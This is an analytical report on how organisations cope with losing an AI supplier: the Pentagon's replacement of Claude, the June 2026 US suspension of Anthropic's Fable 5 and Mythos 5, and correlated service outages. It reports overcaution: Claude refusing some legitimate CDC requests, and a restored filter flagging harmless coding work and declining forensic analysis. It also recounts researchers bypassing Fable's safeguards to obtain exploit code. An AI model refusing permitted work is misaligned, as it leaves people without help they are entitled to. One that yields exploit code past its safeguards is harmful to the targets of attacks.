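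Integration was probably the larger obstacle. According to Reuters, Maven contained many prompts and automated workflows that its builders had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir had to choose another model and rebuild parts of the software. Pentagon developers also faced losing agents they had built to sift large amounts of data. Michael conceded that Claude had become "deeply embedded" in the department. He said rival companies had done less to send engineers to work alongside customers and adapt products to their needs.

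Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster, presumably because they had built less around it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the ban, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. But an agency could stop using Claude before it had found a replacement. On 2 March, three days after the order to stop using Claude, the health department was still asking staff to identify what depended on it and what might replace it.

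Staff then had to learn what kinds of mistakes the new models make. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust machines too much), expected a slightly higher risk early in the transition. Operators who had spent months with Claude knew which of its answers to double-check. With a new model, they would look for Claude's mistakes and could miss different ones.

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Staff who expect the old supplier to return have little reason to rebuild their tools for a new one. A settlement was a reasonable bet in March, since Michael emailed Anthropic on 4 March, the day after the formal designation,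 that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### The forecasts and the outcome

In mid-March Michael told a defence conference that the advanced models were proving largely interchangeable. He was "pretty confident" of replacing Claude before the deadline and expected "minimal" disruption, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was more cautious. He said it would take more than a month just to start moving the operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

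| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Senior Pentagon official, February: leaving would be very painful | Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, and some staff lost tools they had made |
| Michael, March: finished before the six-month deadline | Finished about 39 days after it |
| Michael, March: minimal disruption | Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel |
| Saunders, March: 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system | A little over seven months for the whole department |

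Michael was closer to the truth than the most pessimistic contractors. No supplier's model proved impossible to replace, and a delay of 39 days is modest for a department of three million people. He was roughly right about the models, but he treated the model as the whole system and so was too optimistic about the software and habits that had developed around one of them.

The deadline may also have been unrealistic from the start. Hegseth set it in a social media post on the day of the ban, apparently based on what the administration wanted rather than on any inventory of where Claude was used.

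### When Claude left Maven

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the military had moved all the Maven and other Palantir work "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and a spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement.

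The BBC had asked because several people with knowledge of the matter said Claude was still widely used. They included former defence officials and contractors who had worked closely with the Pentagon on AI. They said the military had used Claude as recently as the previous week for research, intelligence analysis and operations against Iran. Several said this work had run partly through Maven. Kahn told the BBC that the delay showed such systems "are not just plug and play".

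These accounts may conflict less sharply than they seem to. The BBC's sources date the continued use to late September but don't explicitly say that Claude was still inside Maven then. Michael's figure of 90 per cent allows for some use elsewhere. It is also unclear what he was counting. If he meant software systems, the remaining tenth could have included a few with very many users.

Different parts of the military also stopped using Claude at different times. The Marine Corps said on 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In late May, Bloomberg still described the military as relying heavily on Claude in Maven. Palantir might have changed the standard model but left Claude available to some users, in which case Michael and the BBC's sources could both be describing what they saw.

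Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Michael was defending the policy in court and had promised a smooth transition. Some of the BBC's sources spoke anonymously, and some may have wanted to keep a tool they liked. The firmest conclusion is that the Pentagon was still using Claude somewhere after the original deadline, since Michael's own figures imply it. Whether Maven was still using Claude is unresolved.

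### Whether the replacements were as good

Michael said in September that Maven users who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic", and that they found Grok much faster than both. Two people told the BBC that OpenAI's tools had spread in some military departments in recent months. This supports his claim a little, although people also adopt a new tool when their employer takes away the old one.

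In March, however, Pentagon staff and contractors had told Reuters that Claude was better than the alternatives, and one contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts could be accurate, because the models changed a good deal in six months. Michael was also comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with a product that the Pentagon was abandoning. The Pentagon had probably stopped installing new versions of Claude in Maven, in which case his users were partly comparing a new model with an old one.

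The trial with 25 users might have provided more evidence, but the Pentagon has not released its results. It was also very small. If two models were equally good and each user chose between them at random, at least 15 of the 25 users would prefer the first model in about 21 per cent of such trials. At least 18 would have to prefer the same model before chance became an unlikely explanation. The trial also apparently measured users' preferences. A targeting officer may prefer a fast, fluent model that makes more mistakes, and Kahn's concern about automation bias is a reason to measure errors directly.

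One official told DefenseScoop, which published Vincent's report, that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The comparison is mainly a complaint about GenAI.mil. According to the official, the platform could not connect to other software, build agents or work inside an inbox, and those limits would slow down any model.

No independent body has published a comparison of the old and new models on the Pentagon's own tasks. The replacements may well be better by now, but the public evidence consists of a statement by the official responsible for the change and some anonymous opinions.

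### Applying the replacement test

The Pentagon did not publish how long it could go without Claude's work or how well a replacement would have to do it. Suppose a commander fighting in Iran could manage for one week without a language model in Maven, and would accept only a replacement that did the same tasks about as well as Claude.

If Claude had become unavailable on 27 February, the Pentagon would have failed the test. OpenAI had a model running somewhere in the department by mid-March, but replacing Claude in Maven took much longer. If Bloomberg was right that Maven still relied on Claude in late May, and Michael's "months ago" means at least two months before 10 September, Maven switched roughly 12 to 19 weeks after the ban. Analysts could have worked by hand in the meantime, as some did with Excel. The dependence was therefore degradable in Shelby's terms, but the work would have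 been much slower during a war.

Claude kept working while the Pentagon prepared its replacements, so Maven's users had almost no interruption even though the change took months. Judged only by the length of the interruption, the replacement succeeded, but its effect on quality is unknown.

Anthropic made this overlap easier because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed copy of the model. In a sworn statement on 17 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude before or during an operation. A second statement a week later omitted that claim and discussed only the risk from updates.

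A buyer that holds a working copy of a model on its own network therefore has some of the protection of an open-weight model, but the copy can still refuse requests as it was trained to. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Michael's fear of a refusal during an operation was therefore more realistic than his fear of a remote shutdown.

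Michael has since said that, regardless of the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", because any single developer might fall behind its rivals. He is surely right, but signing contracts with several suppliers does not by itself give the Pentagon a working backup. The trial showed that each model needs its own prompts, so the Pentagon would have to maintain and test Maven's workflows on at least two models at once. This would add to its costs every year, with little return if it never lost a supplier.

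### Lessons for evaluation and incident response

The lesson about clearance also applies to evaluation. A government that wants a second team for classified tests of dangerous models needs to clear that team before the first one fails. Even a process much faster than Anthropic's 18 months would be too slow for a ministry that needs an answer within 14 days. xAI's approval shows that an alternative is most valuable when the buyer has cleared it before the break with the existing supplier, even if only by a few days.

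Integration is also likely to slow incident responders when they change models. Hugging Face switched within days, probably partly because it was starting a new analysis. A response team that had spent two years building tools around one model might face the same rebuilding work as Palantir, but with days instead of months to do it. It could reduce the risk by regularly running old cases through a backup model and keeping a set of prompts that work with that model.

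The Pentagon chose when to replace Claude and kept it running during the transition. A company under attack has no such overlap, and neither does an evaluator whose access a developer withdraws, so the Pentagon's seven months are a poor guide to how long those losses would last.

The market also favoured the Pentagon unusually well, because several large companies wanted its business and the government could threaten to compel the supplier it was leaving. The market for outside evaluation is small and offers no such choice. Hegseth could accept any model that did the job, whereas an evaluator needs the particular model it is testing.

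User satisfaction is also weaker evidence of quality for safety evaluators than for military models. Soldiers want a model to work, so if they prefer the new one, that is some evidence that it is better. A developer may prefer a new evaluator only because it is more lenient.

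## The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's strongest models

The Pentagon left Anthropic after a dispute over terms. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department interrupted Anthropic's service to customers who wanted to keep using its models. Some relied on them to find flaws in their software before attackers did, so they lost emergency capacity as well as a commercial product.

### What Mythos did for defenders

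Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell openly, so it offered the model only to the defenders it admitted to Project Glasswing. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, the model had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May. That count is Anthropic's own, but Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs with the model, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing it.

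*NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (Katz, 2026) reports that in April Anthropic had publicly named only 12 of the organisations with access. The National Security Agency (NSA) was one of the unnamed users, although it is part of the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Tom's Hardware relayed a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt Mythos to its needs.

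American intelligence agencies also tested Mythos on their own networks in an authorised exercise. In June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and the remark spread widely as news of a real breach. An American official told the Associated Press, in a story published by KIRO 7 as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, that Mythos had identified certain weaknesses within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time.

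Some foreign governments had access too. The NSA's British counterparts said they used Mythos through the UK AI Security Institute, and in April Anthropic planned to offer it to British banks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said some Indian government agencies had recently joined Glasswing. At the end of May, Anthropic told the European Commission it would also admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

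American public bodies were not guaranteed access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA, which helps protect civilian networks in the United States, did not have Mythos. CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce, so it had fewer people to do by hand what others did with the model.

### The order of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

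The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday. It required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond, according to Key's *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (2026).

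Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, within hours of the directive because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic's other models kept working.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and a Glasswing partner. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. With the right prompts, Fable had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. If the technique had given access to Mythos's full capabilities,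 anyone with an ordinary account could have used them in an attack.

Anthropic denied that it had. The company repeated the work with other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models it tried could also write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model than Fable.

Anthropic's argument is fairly strong, although it was defending its own product and a test of one known technique cannot rule out a worse one. The government's testers at CAISI later examined both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that was already true on 12 June, the case for an emergency recall is hard to see.

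Export control was also an odd legal instrument to choose. A way around a model's safeguards works equally well for Americans and foreigners, so barring foreigners would not have fixed the fault. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that officials wanted a safety intervention and used export control because it was the only tool immediately available. On this reading, the government was not trying to cut off its allies, but foreign customers could still lose access in the next emergency because the same tool remains available.

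### How access returned

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It removed the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The first American users to regain Mythos 5 had therefore been without it for 14 days, and Fable 5's users had been without theirs for 19. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the government.

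In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to warn it quickly about serious ways round the safeguards. Anthropic further promised staff to work alongside government testers and computing power for government research.

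Fable was less useful to defenders after it was restored. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Less than two weeks later, Hugging Face found that Fable would not analyse much of the attack on its systems. Nobody has established that the new filter caused this, and Fable's safeguards had been unusually broad from the start. But a buyer that plans to wait out an interruption should consider that the restored service may be worse.

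Customers also could not estimate how long the wait would be. Some of the delay came from training and testing the filter, but politics may also have mattered. Anthropic's Dario Amodei met President Trump at the G7 summit in France, and on 21 June Trump said he no longer saw Amodei as a national security threat. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. In hindsight, most customers could have waited, but a prudent customer would have started moving its work elsewhere on 12 June.

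### What defenders used in the meantime

The best substitute for Mythos 5 was its predecessor, Mythos Preview. The directive named only the two new models, so some early Glasswing members kept access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that Cisco, which makes network equipment, and Dragos, an industrial security firm, confirmed this. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who could keep it. Security teams without Mythos Preview moved to Opus 4.8.

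The timing limited the damage, because Fable had been available for only three days and hardly anyone had built important systems around it. Defenders who kept Mythos Preview went back to roughly what they had been using on 8 June. A similar order six months after the release would have done far more harm, because customers would have adapted their tools and working habits to the new model, as the Pentagon had with Claude.

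| User | Loss in June | Fallback | Return of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 and other models on general sale | 1 July |
| American infrastructure organisations | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview, for those that kept it | From 26 June, for about 100 |
| Parts of the NSA | Mythos 5 | Possibly earlier versions | Not public |
| ENISA | Its invitation to use Mythos | Models on general sale | First access to Mythos 5 confirmed in September |

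Accounts differ on whether ENISA had access before the suspension. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) listed it among the organisations that had gained access and then lost it. According to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026), the European Commission said on 1 July that the invitation had not yet turned into effective access. The Commission was negotiating the access, so its account is more likely to be right. If so, ENISA lost a service it was expecting and had no work in progress to rescue.

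Suppose a bank could tolerate 10 days without its strongest scanner and would accept nothing weaker than Mythos Preview. An early Glasswing member that had kept the preview would have had an adequate replacement immediately. An American bank that had only Mythos 5 would have exceeded its limit by at least four days, and a European one by much more, although all three banks had the same supplier and faced the same order.

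### Why parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

Two anonymous sources told DiMolfetta that some NSA analysts learned on Friday 19 June, a week after the directive, that they would lose access to Mythos 5. One source said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. DiMolfetta attributed the loss to the export controls, but a version of his story on a sister site was headlined *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, which suggests the Pentagon's dispute with the company as a cause.

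The dates suggest that the export control directive ended the NSA's use of Mythos in June. The NSA was still using the model in April, after the supply chain designation, so something new must have happened to end that use. The directive did not cover American analysts, but they could hardly use a model that Anthropic had withdrawn from everyone.

The Pentagon dispute may still have made the NSA more vulnerable. An American official told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. If the designation had kept the NSA from signing its own ordinary contract, the agency would have had no other source of access when Anthropic withdrew the new model from Glasswing partners. This would reconcile the two explanations, but no official has confirmed it.

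It is also unclear why the analysts heard a week late, which work stopped, and when they got the model back. The loss was probably partial, since Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic was still working closely with the NSA after the ban. Whatever the exact cause, the American government disrupted one of its own intelligence agencies by restricting a company's exports.

### How good the alternatives were

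More than 100 security professionals asked the government to lift the directive. They wrote that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". According to SC Media, they argued that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the open-weight Kimi had capabilities similar to those described in Amazon's report.

Two points in their letter are in tension. If other models were nearly as good, the ban did little to stop attackers but also did little harm to defenders, yet the signatories warned that depriving defenders of the best tools was dangerous. Both points can be true if the models were close on easy tasks and further apart on hard ones. Amazon's technique had produced only easy work. Anthropic maintained that on harder work Mythos 5 was better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic was assessing its own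 product, but it had little reason to exaggerate the model's danger while asking the government to release it.

The comparisons from June suggest that a company reviewing ordinary code could have switched to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 that evening with little loss. A team looking for flaws that experts had missed for years would probably have found fewer of them, but nobody published a test measuring how many fewer.

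OpenAI was the main commercial alternative. Besides its general models, it offered defenders special help through its Daybreak and Trusted Access for Cyber programmes. A team that had already passed OpenAI's checks could have switched quickly, but a new applicant might have spent much of the 19 days waiting for approval. The Commerce Department could also have given OpenAI the same order.

The department could not control Kimi K2.7 once users had downloaded it. In Anthropic's tests, the model matched Fable on the flaws in Amazon's report, which were the easy ones.

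Human specialists could replace Mythos for a single important system, but not at nearly the same scale. If a good specialist finds one severe flaw a week, the 10,000 flaws that Mythos Preview found by late May would take about 10,000 weeks of work. At 46 working weeks a year, that would occupy more than 200 specialists for a year. Many teams needed more people even while they had the model, because specialists are often better at judging which flaws matter and somebody still has to write and test the repairs.

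The gap has changed since June. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and on 22 September Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna, all new general models. In May the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a developer whose model could handle tasks half as long as Mythos 5 could in June would reach Mythos 5's June level by early November.

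But Anthropic released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners on 1 September. Defenders who need the abilities Mythos had in June probably have several suppliers by now, though those who need to keep up with the strongest attackers may still have only one or two.

### Foreign customers and two gatekeepers

A customer outside the United States can use a model like Mythos only if Anthropic accepts the customer as a partner and the US government allows the export. Either can end the service on its own, and approval from one does not help the customer get approval from the other.

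Britain's close relationship with Anthropic did not protect British users. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested both Mythos and Fable before their release, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Downing Street asked the White House for an exemption, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The European Commission also raised the matter with Washington and said the controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews (2026).

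ENISA's experience shows that the company can be as slow as the state to provide access. Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, and the two sides then negotiated its type and scope for months, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The Commission confirmed on 10 September, more than 100 days after the offer, that ENISA had Mythos 5. The export controls were in force for only 18 of those days, though they left foreign access uncertain for longer. It is impossible to say how much of the remaining delay came from Anthropic's caution, ENISA's own conditions or Washington's wishes. Nine days before the Commission's confirmation, Anthropic had launched a newer model, Mythos 5.1, without giving ENISA access to it.

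The British institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described a fear that American developers were becoming protectionist. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States. Some British officials suspected that the American government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but nobody has confirmed this.

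The government's involvement became clearer later in September. According to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month, so the policy may have let American testers go first without excluding foreign testers.

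If the British team went second, it might not start until after the companies released the new models on 22 September, which would be too late to warn anyone beforehand.

In October the White House reversed its decision to block British testing, according to Telegraph reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Britain had therefore lost early access and regained it within about four months, largely because of decisions made in another country.

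The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, who concluded that any British AI strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI) beyond the next two years "is unserious". He is right that early access depends on American goodwill, but AISI also offers developers useful testing. It was one of the outside bodies that helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before launch, and a developer that wants to avoid another recall has good reason to use the best testers it can find. This gives Britain some bargaining power with the companies, though less with the White House.

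A domestic supplier would reduce this dependence but would take time to build. French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, a French AI developer, and the British minister pointed to £1.6 billion of public investment in AI companies and hardware. Neither effort could have provided a replacement for Mythos in June. In the meantime, a foreign government can keep an open-weight model ready and avoid making any essential service depend on the newest American model.

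The next order could be worse for foreign customers, even if it is better written. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need controls to establish AI users' nationality. Such controls would let a developer obey a similar directive and still serve Americans. In June, American companies and security experts also lost the models and pressed for their return. If only foreigners lose access next time, far fewer Americans may press the government to restore it.

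### Limits on new releases since June

Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for testing the most advanced models for up to a month before release. After June, it was harder to believe that the system was voluntary. The White House denies that it approves releases, but when the ban on Fable ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*).

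The denial may be legally accurate, since developers have no general duty to get permission. But in practice, a developer that has seen a rival lose its best product will be reluctant to release a model while officials still have doubts. Customers then depend on a process with no published standard and no deadline. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with clear and fair procedures. Such a statute would make interruptions easier to predict, but not necessarily rarer.

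Developers also limit access voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause disrupted customers much less than the June order because it took away nothing they were already using. But it has no end date, and Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough.

The pause applies to general release, so Anthropic could still offer new models to selected partners, as it did with Mythos. Partner access would then be more valuable than before. A hospital or a small country's cyber agency without that access would have to defend itself with older models for an unknown period. Meanwhile, other developers, including those whose models attackers can download, would continue to release new ones.

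## Backup providers that fail together

On 18 November 2025 a fault in Cloudflare's network, which carries the traffic of many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare takes down half the internet* lists both among the thousands of sites that went fully or partly offline. A customer with accounts at both companies could easily have found neither one working, whereas customers who lost Anthropic's newest models in the June 2026 suspension could still turn to OpenAI.

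*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traced the fault to a change in database permissions. The change made a query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's software uses to tell bots from human visitors. The software had room for 200 entries and normally used about 60. The new file went over the limit, and the program that handles customer traffic crashed. Cloudflare sends a fresh copy of the file to its whole network every few minutes, so the fault spread quickly. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

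Cloudflare had a backup of its own, an older version of the same program, and at 13:05 its engineers moved two internal services onto it. This helped only partly, because the older version read the same faulty file. It did not crash, but it gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people.

The outage also made it harder for customers to leave. Most of them could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that was down. Customers who were locked out had to wait if their emergency plan began with changing a setting there.

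Cloudflare had another, much narrower outage in February 2026. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that a change withdrew the internet routes of some customers who bring their own network addresses. The closest parallel in 2026 came in September and was apparently unrelated to Cloudflare.

### Three AI services down on one morning

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. The times below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and from the incident records cited in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

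| Service | Trouble (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | About 13:30 to 17:07 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| Claude | About 13:30 to 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 to 15:17, then a second period that ended by 16:55 | A routing error for the first period |

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic had signed a deal earlier in the year to lease computing power from SpaceXAI. Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, so the Memphis outage probably affected both, although Anthropic has not confirmed this. OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour later and had a different stated cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and Cloudflare had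 reported no major incident at the time. OpenAI's outage therefore probably overlapped with the other two by coincidence.

Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no incident.

Duke University offers its staff and students both ChatGPT and Claude. Its notice, *AI* (2026), first confirmed a problem with OpenAI's services and then, at 15:29 UTC, added that Claude was having problems too. Duke had more than one supplier, as advice on supplier concentration usually recommends, but for part of that morning neither was working properly.

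Losing access to a model for a few hours would hardly matter to an evaluator with a report due in 14 days, but it could matter a great deal to a company with an intruder in its systems, especially if the company's monitoring relies on the same model.

### What rival services share

Rival AI services depend on many of the same suppliers. Cen and colleagues describe a supply chain that runs from chip designers and manufacturers, such as Nvidia and TSMC, through cloud companies to AI developers. They warn that where a few companies control a layer of this chain, a local failure can spread through the whole system.

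The cloud layer has already failed several times. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the network-testing company Ookla counted more than 315,000 American user complaints about a fault at Amazon's cloud on 20 October 2025, and nearly 96,000 about a fault at Microsoft's cloud nine days later. OPB's *Cloudflare outage impacts thousands, disrupts transit systems, ChatGPT, X and more* (2025) reports that Microsoft attributed its outage to a configuration change. At both Microsoft and Cloudflare, a routine change caused a failure across much of the service.

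Infrastructure was also the primary cause of incidents in Microsoft services that run language models, according to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025).

If a chip factory in Taiwan stopped production, the chips already in data centres would keep working, so no AI service would go down that week. But a backup provider could not expand to take on new customers. A flaw in a widely used chip or in the software that controls it could affect several developers much sooner.

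Software packages are pieces of shared code that programmers download from public registries such as npm and PyPI. A registry outage mostly affects new installations rather than running services. A faulty or malicious version of a popular package is more dangerous, because rival companies might install it on the same day.

A buyer cannot easily find out how much two suppliers have in common. Cen and colleagues worked from public documents, which leave out private deals, and new connections can appear quickly, as the lease between Anthropic and SpaceXAI did. Suppliers can also fail together without sharing anything physical. For example, rival developers' safeguards can block the same forensic work because they guard against the same misuse.

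### How much a second supplier helps

A simple calculation from reliability engineering shows why a small amount of sharing matters so much. Let p be the probability that a provider is down at a random moment. Let b be the share of its failures that are common-cause failures and so take down the other provider too. The probability that both are down is then about

bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both providers fail separately at the same time. If each provider is down 1 per cent of the time, p is 0.01, and a customer with one supplier loses about 88 hours of service a year. The table gives the loss for a customer with two or three suppliers.

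| Share of failures with a common cause | Two providers down together | Three providers down together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001, or 53 minutes a year | 0.000001, or 32 seconds a year |
| 0.05 | 0.00059, or 5.2 hours a year | 0.00050, or 4.4 hours a year |
| 0.1 | 0.00108, or 9.5 hours a year | 0.00100, or 8.8 hours a year |

When a tenth of their failures are shared, the two providers are down together about eleven times as often as they would be if they shared nothing. The second provider is still well worth having, since it cuts downtime from 88 hours a year to 9.5. Adding a third provider that relies on the same shared layer cuts only about another 40 minutes. If the third shared nothing with the others, all three would be down together for less than 6 minutes a year.

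The calculation assumes that the providers are equally reliable, that a common cause always disables all of them, and that their other failures are independent. It also assumes that the customer can switch instantly and that the backup has room for the extra work. Real customers will take longer to switch, and their backups will have less spare capacity.

Dividing the formula by p² gives b/p + (1 − b)², the factor by which the shared layer multiplies joint outages. This factor rises as providers become more reliable. If each provider were down 5 per cent of the time and a tenth of failures were shared, joint outages would be only 2.8 times as common. As each company improves its own engineering, the shared layer therefore accounts for more of the remaining risk.

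Estimates of p depend on what counts as an outage. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related infrastructure. From January 2025 to late October 2026, Anthropic had 303 disruptions that affected software developers and lasted between an hour and a day, totalling 838 hours. OpenAI had 175, totalling 887 hours. Each total is a little over 5 per cent of the period, but many disruptions affect only some models or users.

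The earlier *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) used a narrower measure and covered outages that the companies themselves reported up to August 2024. ChatGPT had 5,185 minutes of full or partial outage in about 19 months, or roughly 0.6 per cent of the time, and Claude had 3,017 minutes in about 14 months, or roughly 0.5 per cent. A value of 1 per cent lies between the two studies' figures and is reasonable for illustration.

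Much less is known about b. Among the disruptions in Wu's registry with a stated cause, 27 per cent came from an upstream cloud company and 14 per cent from network routing. But 95 per cent of status reports gave no cause. Chu and colleagues similarly found that OpenAI published a post-mortem for only 29 of its 365 incidents and Anthropic for only 2 of 141. If every upstream cloud failure hit both providers, and they had no other shared causes of failure, b would be 0.27 and they would be down together for about 24 hours a year. Rivals don't all use the same cloud, so cloud failures probably add less than 0.27 to b.

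Failures can also coincide without any shared component. Chu and colleagues found strong weekly patterns in the failures at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose two services fail only during the busiest third of the week, and each is down 3 per cent of that time. Each is down 1 per cent of the time overall, but their outages overlap three times as often as the simple calculation predicts.

Simultaneous disruptions are therefore weak evidence of a common cause. On Wu's broad count, chance alone would have produced about 46 hours in which Anthropic and OpenAI both had some disruption. Determining whether the two share a weakness requires knowing what caused the disruptions as well as when they happened, and the companies seldom publish the causes.

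### When everyone moves to the backup

A backup can be working when the main provider fails and go down soon afterwards, because the failed provider's customers all arrive at once. Consider three services that normally handle 60, 30 and 10 per cent of demand. If the largest fails and half its customers turn to the second, the load on the second doubles. If the second has a fifth more capacity than it normally needs, it can answer only 60 per cent of requests, and the unanswered ones will include some from its existing customers.

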